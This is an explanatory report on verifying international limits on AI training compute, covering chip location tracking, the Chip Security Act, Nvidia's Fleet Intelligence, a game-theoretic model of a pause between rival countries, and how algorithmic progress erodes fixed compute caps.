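The choice of who or what conducts the tests also involves a trade-off between protecting secrets and finding unexpected problems. Fixed software can protect secrets by reporting only a pass or fail, but its developers have to anticipate every problem. Human auditors can investigate anything odd, but they learn secrets in the process. An AI auditor could in theory investigate in the same way and then have its memory wiped, if both sides trusted it to do the job.

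Inspectors who distrust the chips the company used to train its model may have to adapt its code to run on their own chips. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees estimated that imitating an AI chip in software takes about 10,000 times as much computing power. Doing this for the 60 segments above would take about 60 times as much computing power as the whole original run.

In at least one small pilot, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used Confidential Computing to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. Anthropic took part willingly, so the pilot tested whether the arrangement could work between cooperating partners, but not whether a hostile state could defeat it.

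### Why capabilities and uses are harder to check

Inspectors can compare the amount of compute used with a limit, but capability tests can miss capabilities that a model has. Inspectors must also know that the model they tested is the one the company uses. Secure hardware can help confirm this by comparing the weights, but Scher and Thiergart warn that it won't make the tests themselves reliable, because researchers are still learning how to measure many important properties of AI systems.

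Small changes to a model are hard to check too. Inspectors might confirm that 90% of a model's training data complied with a ban on, say, weapons research, but they might not be able to confirm that all of it did, because training on the last few per cent takes little computing power. A company could also train a model further after it had passed a test.

To check how a model is used, inspectors have to look at what people ask it and what it answers, which includes private and commercial information. A harmful use may also need only a few chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one closely monitored data centre, so that inspectors at least know where all its use happens.

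They also propose a physical limit that separates training from ordinary use. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. Text takes up little space, so even one megabyte per second is enough to serve many users. Training a model across several groups requires the chips to exchange *gradients*, the corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits, each full exchange is 140 gigabytes and would take about 39 hours at that speed, and a normal training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

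Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing any code, and it would need only minor changes to existing technology. They couldn't use it to find out whether users were writing poetry or malware. It would also become less effective if developers learned to train models with much less communication between chips.

### Checking where the chips are

Inspectors can make these checks only if they know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and data centres are easier to disguise. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in.

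A remote check relies on the speed of light. A server sends a signal to a chip and measures how long the reply takes:

maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shanghai would take at least about 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur. A reply within 5 milliseconds would prove that the chip was no more than 750 km away. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, and the check fails if someone extracts the key.

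In a similar real case, Bloomberg found advanced Nvidia hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Checking the buyer before the sale had not prevented the servers from reaching Shanghai.

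In May 2025, American legislators proposed such checks in the Chip Security Act. Its sponsors say it would require location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version by 42 votes to none in March 2026. That version did not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and it let the Commerce Department waive some of the rules, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

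The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but periodic visits to the buyer would count as one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a buyer who knows the date can prepare. She writes as a layperson who read the bill, but her point is sound, and the department could address it when it writes the detailed rules.

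The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

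On 3 December 2026, the last committee chair whose approval the Chip Security Act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was not law at that point, but it will probably become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

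Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that estimates where its chips are. Customers install a program on their servers, and the tool estimates each chip's location partly from network delays. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could then use the results in its audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery.

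The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, which made it a much larger field trial than the British pilot but still small compared with the 1.5 million or more H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024 alone. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement takes effect (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026) or what happens to a customer that refuses (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). A chip's location also does not show who is using it over the internet.

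### Rivals that inspect each other, and suppliers that inspect buyers

Two rivals can agree to inspect each other. China might admit American inspectors because Chinese inspectors could visit American data centres, and either country could stop cooperating if the other abused the arrangement. Both would help design the sensors and guard the trusted clusters.

A dependent state usually cannot inspect the supplying state in return. American officials may learn who uses G42's chips in Abu Dhabi, but the published terms don't let the UAE inspect a data centre in Texas. Nvidia knew more about Malaysia's chip purchases than the Malaysian government did, and after the Shanghai discovery the country's trade minister had to urge the company to disclose more about who was buying its chips.

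The supplier may also learn more than it needs to check the agreement. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software measures how busy the chips are, how much power they use and how fast they exchange data, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. These measurements could suggest whether a customer is training a model or running one. The software sends its data to a cloud service that Nvidia operates, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive every customer's location data. A dependent company's contract should therefore state who can see the measurements and whether Nvidia may use them for anything besides audits.

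Remote control of chips would be a greater risk. Engineers could design chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a signed permission. This design would enforce a limit as well as check it. But if the supplier issued the permissions, it could shut down another country's AI services during an unrelated dispute. Jacobs reports that Fleet Intelligence can't disable chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this danger. Any shutdown could require approval from several parties. Alternatively, the dependent state could issue its own permissions while inspectors watched, so that the inspectors would know about every active chip but couldn't shut any down. The state would also need to keep backup equipment for issuing permissions somewhere safe. Even with these measures, a supplier could still refuse to sell the next generation of chips.

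A dependent state would find a third-party inspectorate easier to trust, though it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. It could also leave punishment to governments, as the IAEA does, whereas the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) both checks buyers and penalises them.

A dependent party can also limit what it has to prove. If it only needs to show that it trained a particular model as it declared, inspectors don't have to search for hidden data centres. That would suit a company that wants to reassure a customer or investor, but it wouldn't satisfy a supplier worried about secret projects.

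### Hidden sites, small runs and doubtful findings

A register of AI chips cannot be complete if it begins after companies have sold millions of them. Inspectors could ask owners to declare their chips and could trace many through sales records, but smuggled chips have no reliable records. Satellite images, electricity use and orders for cooling equipment may reveal a large secret site, but they are less useful for finding smaller sites that look like ordinary data centres.

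Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor relatively small data centres. Small gaps in different checks can also add up, so Baker and colleagues suggest making each check stricter than the overall limit, for example by setting its threshold at half the level. This would catch more violations but also bring more legitimate projects under inspection.

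Many findings will be ambiguous, such as a broken camera or a cluster that used 4% more power than expected. Inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then investigate one site, demand closer monitoring, or require the operator to pause some of its chips. Partial penalties would come last. The agreement could treat an operator's refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. A dependent state would want the agreement to specify these steps and their deadlines, because a supplier allowed to act on suspicion alone could stop deliveries after the first unexplained reading.

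## How long a limit on computing power can hold

Detecting a violation is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. That time can shrink even if everyone complies, because countries continue to add chips. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations (FLOP), so a fixed FLOP cap allows more capable models every year.

### A pause between two rivals

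*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a November preprint, models the effect of the extra chips. In its scenario, two countries can build frontier AI, and the *follower* is six months behind the *leader*. They agree to stop making their AI models more capable for 36 months but to continue safety research. A country makes a *secret advance* if it resumes capability research during the pause.

The follower progresses through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's knowledge:

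follower's speed = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 10.6% in the example. When the leader stands still, diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because the follower has less left to learn. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed *a* and the gap at the start were G, catching up would take

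catch-up time = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

In the full example the follower's own research accelerates, and it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, with or without a pause. The later a follower begins a secret advance, the more computing power it has. If it began one year into the pause, it would reach the leader's frozen level in 8.6 months. If it began two years in, it would need 5.7 months. The leader therefore has less time to detect and respond to the violation (its *response window*), even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

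### When both countries prefer to keep the pause

Each country compares four outcomes. In the example, each values joint restraint at C = 2.5, advancing secretly while the other does not respond at T = 3.2, an open race at R = 1.0, and waiting while the other advances at 0.6. Monitoring has an intensity *m*, the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a continuing violation. Each country pays a *monitoring cost* of η = 27 per unit of intensity.

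A country that cheats gets T if nobody finds out in time. If inspectors do find out, the other country restarts its programme and both end up in the race. Cheating doesn't pay if

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln((T − R) ÷ (C − R))

Here *w* is the response window in months and ξ measures the temptation to cheat, which is 0.383 in the example. But a country will pay for monitoring only if restraint, minus the cost, is still at least as good as a race:

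m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least ξη ÷ (C − R):

0.383 × 27 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 6.9 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain from the pause. Before then, the pause can hold, but it can also fail, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

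A pause that meets the condition still isn't safe, because at the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would catch a secret advance in time in only about 32% of cases. That is enough to make cheating not worth the risk at these payoffs, but a government that feared disaster from a single successful violation would want a much higher chance of detection.

### What moves the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
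|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified, matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring cost halved | 31.8 |
| Monitoring cost doubled | Never supportable |
| Two months needed to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader, with no diffusion | Never supportable |
| Leader would win 60% of control in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |

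Under *matched safety research*, the follower does as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this. This makes joint restraint safer, which raises its value from 2.5 to about 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring.

The figure of 31.8 comes from halving the monitoring cost without the safety research. The example also ends at that point, because the follower then needs at least the remaining 4.2 months of the pause to catch up. Making both changes would therefore give the same date.

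These dates come from an illustrative model and don't predict how long a real treaty would last. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and acknowledges that the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. A follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. If only that milestone mattered, the follower's secret advance would not be decisive.

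The game also assumes lower risks than the scenario it is based on, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. With the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather wait than race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The pause can then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. By comparison, Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, includes a five-year pause between the United States and China.

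The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates because it doesn't depend on the choice of payoffs. It follows from the assumption that the follower's computing power grows while both countries' capabilities stay frozen.

### How better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

In Gan's model, countries that comply stop all capability research. A cap on training compute alone leaves developers free to improve their algorithms. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 20 times as much training compute as the cap allows, and that the compute needed for it falls by a factor of *r* each year. The gap closes in

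ln 20 ÷ ln r years

At threefold a year that is 2.7 years, and at sixfold it is 1.7.

The threefold figure used in the draft treaty comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, whose data ended in 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. It compared Meta's LLaMA models, which come in families that share a training recipe, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds. It attributed the rest of the improvement among leading models to better algorithms and data. Its central estimate is sixfold a year, but the three LLaMA families separately give about fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold.

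MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method, drawing lines through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. The median line implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average implies 60-fold. The post's overall guess for the following year is 20-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and estimates tenfold.

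| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Range given | Time to close a twentyfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 2.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.3 years |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 1 year |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious range of two- to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study. The ranges are wide because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy to measure progress. A twentyfold gap would last more than four years at a rate of twofold a year, but about nine months at fiftyfold.

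The size of the gap is even less certain than the speed, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability would take. These studies measure how quickly developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. For example, Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times their treaty's cap. A developer could match it within the cap after about 15 months if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or after about seven months if it falls tenfold.

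### Whether a cap would slow the progress that erodes it

Past rates of algorithmic progress may not continue under a cap, because some improvements help more in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older one. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the combined efficiency gain from improvements since the older design is more than 20,000-fold. If much of the measured progress came from making training runs larger, stopping that growth would also make the cap lose its effect more slowly. But the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

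Researchers also disagree about how much compute it takes to discover improvements. A University of Chicago team found, in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counts how many known innovations would have been possible under various caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per run would leave plenty of room for experiments, since it is a million times the compute used in the largest experiment that Gundlach and colleagues ran.

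Developers could also keep improving their data. Epoch AI suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, including text written by stronger models. The draft treaty lets existing large models keep running, so developers could still distil smaller ones from them. In one early case, a distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute.

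*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other gaps in a training cap. A finished model can become more capable without further training if it works longer on each question. Fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for its original training. The draft treaty separately limits further training, but most compute thresholds don't count the time a model spends on each answer.

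### Ways to keep a limit from eroding

An agreement could lower its cap on a schedule. The Iran deal also changed its caps on set dates, but it loosened them. To keep pace with threefold annual progress, the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. With tenfold annual progress, it would have to fall to 10²¹.

Scher and colleagues warn that the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor would shrink at the same rate. The treaty's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites would fall to five after one year and below one after three, at which point inspectors would have to account for every H100. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as thresholds drop.

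A schedule of cuts to the compute limit lets a dependent party plan ahead, but the party may have to keep learning new methods just to maintain its current capabilities. If the limit fell threefold each year, it would rule out the middle power's national language model, which takes 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, after about eight months. A company with the newest methods could train an equally good model with less compute, but a country without access to those methods would have to accept a worse one.

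With *periodic review*, negotiators don't have to guess the rate of progress in advance, but they need to meet often. In the three years between the draft treaty's reviews, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold at the slowest of the four central estimates and 1,000-fold at Epoch AI's. Reviewers also need a reliable sign that progress has sped up. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues' capability scale revealed a sudden doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it gave a false alarm on average 38% of the time when nothing had changed.

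*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments should act early because nobody can reliably identify a point of no return in advance. Governments that follow this advice could cut a dependent party's limit repeatedly on weak evidence. The dependent party should therefore ask for a vote on any change to the limit, or at least a published formula for setting it, and for the supplier to keep delivering chips after a cut.

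*Limits on research* would slow the algorithmic progress that erodes a limit on computing power. Barnett thinks some would probably be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. A dependent state would have to restrict its scientists' work and let inspectors interview them, and some scientists might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. The state may have few specialists to monitor, but it would give up its best chance of making up for a shortage of chips with better ideas. These limits would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves, and Scher and Thiergart expect that algorithmic work may be automated relatively early.

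A *limit on total chips* would make the response window in Gan's model shrink more slowly, because the window shrinks only while the follower's research capacity grows. If that capacity stopped growing, the window would stay the same length. The limit would have to count processing power, as the American Diffusion Rule did; otherwise a country could replace old chips with faster ones. It would not stop developers from using the same chips more efficiently.

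A limit on a dependent state's chips is easier to verify than a limit on its research and leaves its scientists free to do research, but it preserves the existing inequality between countries. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and instead offering them access to chips over the internet. That would make the chips easier to track but leave the buyers more dependent on the provider.

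### A supplier and a buyer instead of two rivals

Gan's two countries both pause, pay for monitoring, and can restart. An arrangement like G42's has none of this symmetry. The United States hasn't promised to pause anything, and it decides how quickly the buyer's computing power grows. If it stops selling chips, that growth largely stops. It usually responds to a violation by withholding the next delivery, which is quick but leaves the buyer with the chips it already has.

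In Gan's model, a follower that expects a smaller share of control after a race gains less from restraint, so the pause ends sooner. By that reasoning, a small state, which would expect almost no control after a race, would pay hardly anything for monitoring. In practice, the supplier can make restraint more attractive by offering the state access to chips, which it would lose if inspectors caught it cheating. Gan's payoffs don't include such a reward.

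The relationship between the response window and the monitoring needed is still useful. The middle power with 2,000 H100s, for example, could reach the draft treaty's cap in about six days, or 0.2 months. With Gan's figure for temptation, deterring it would take

0.383 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 1.9 findings a month

That is about 60 times the intensity Gan's rivals need at the start of their pause. The exact number means little, because a small state's temptation would be different, but occasional visits would clearly be too slow. The supplier would need to monitor the data centre continuously or keep the buyer from owning that many chips.
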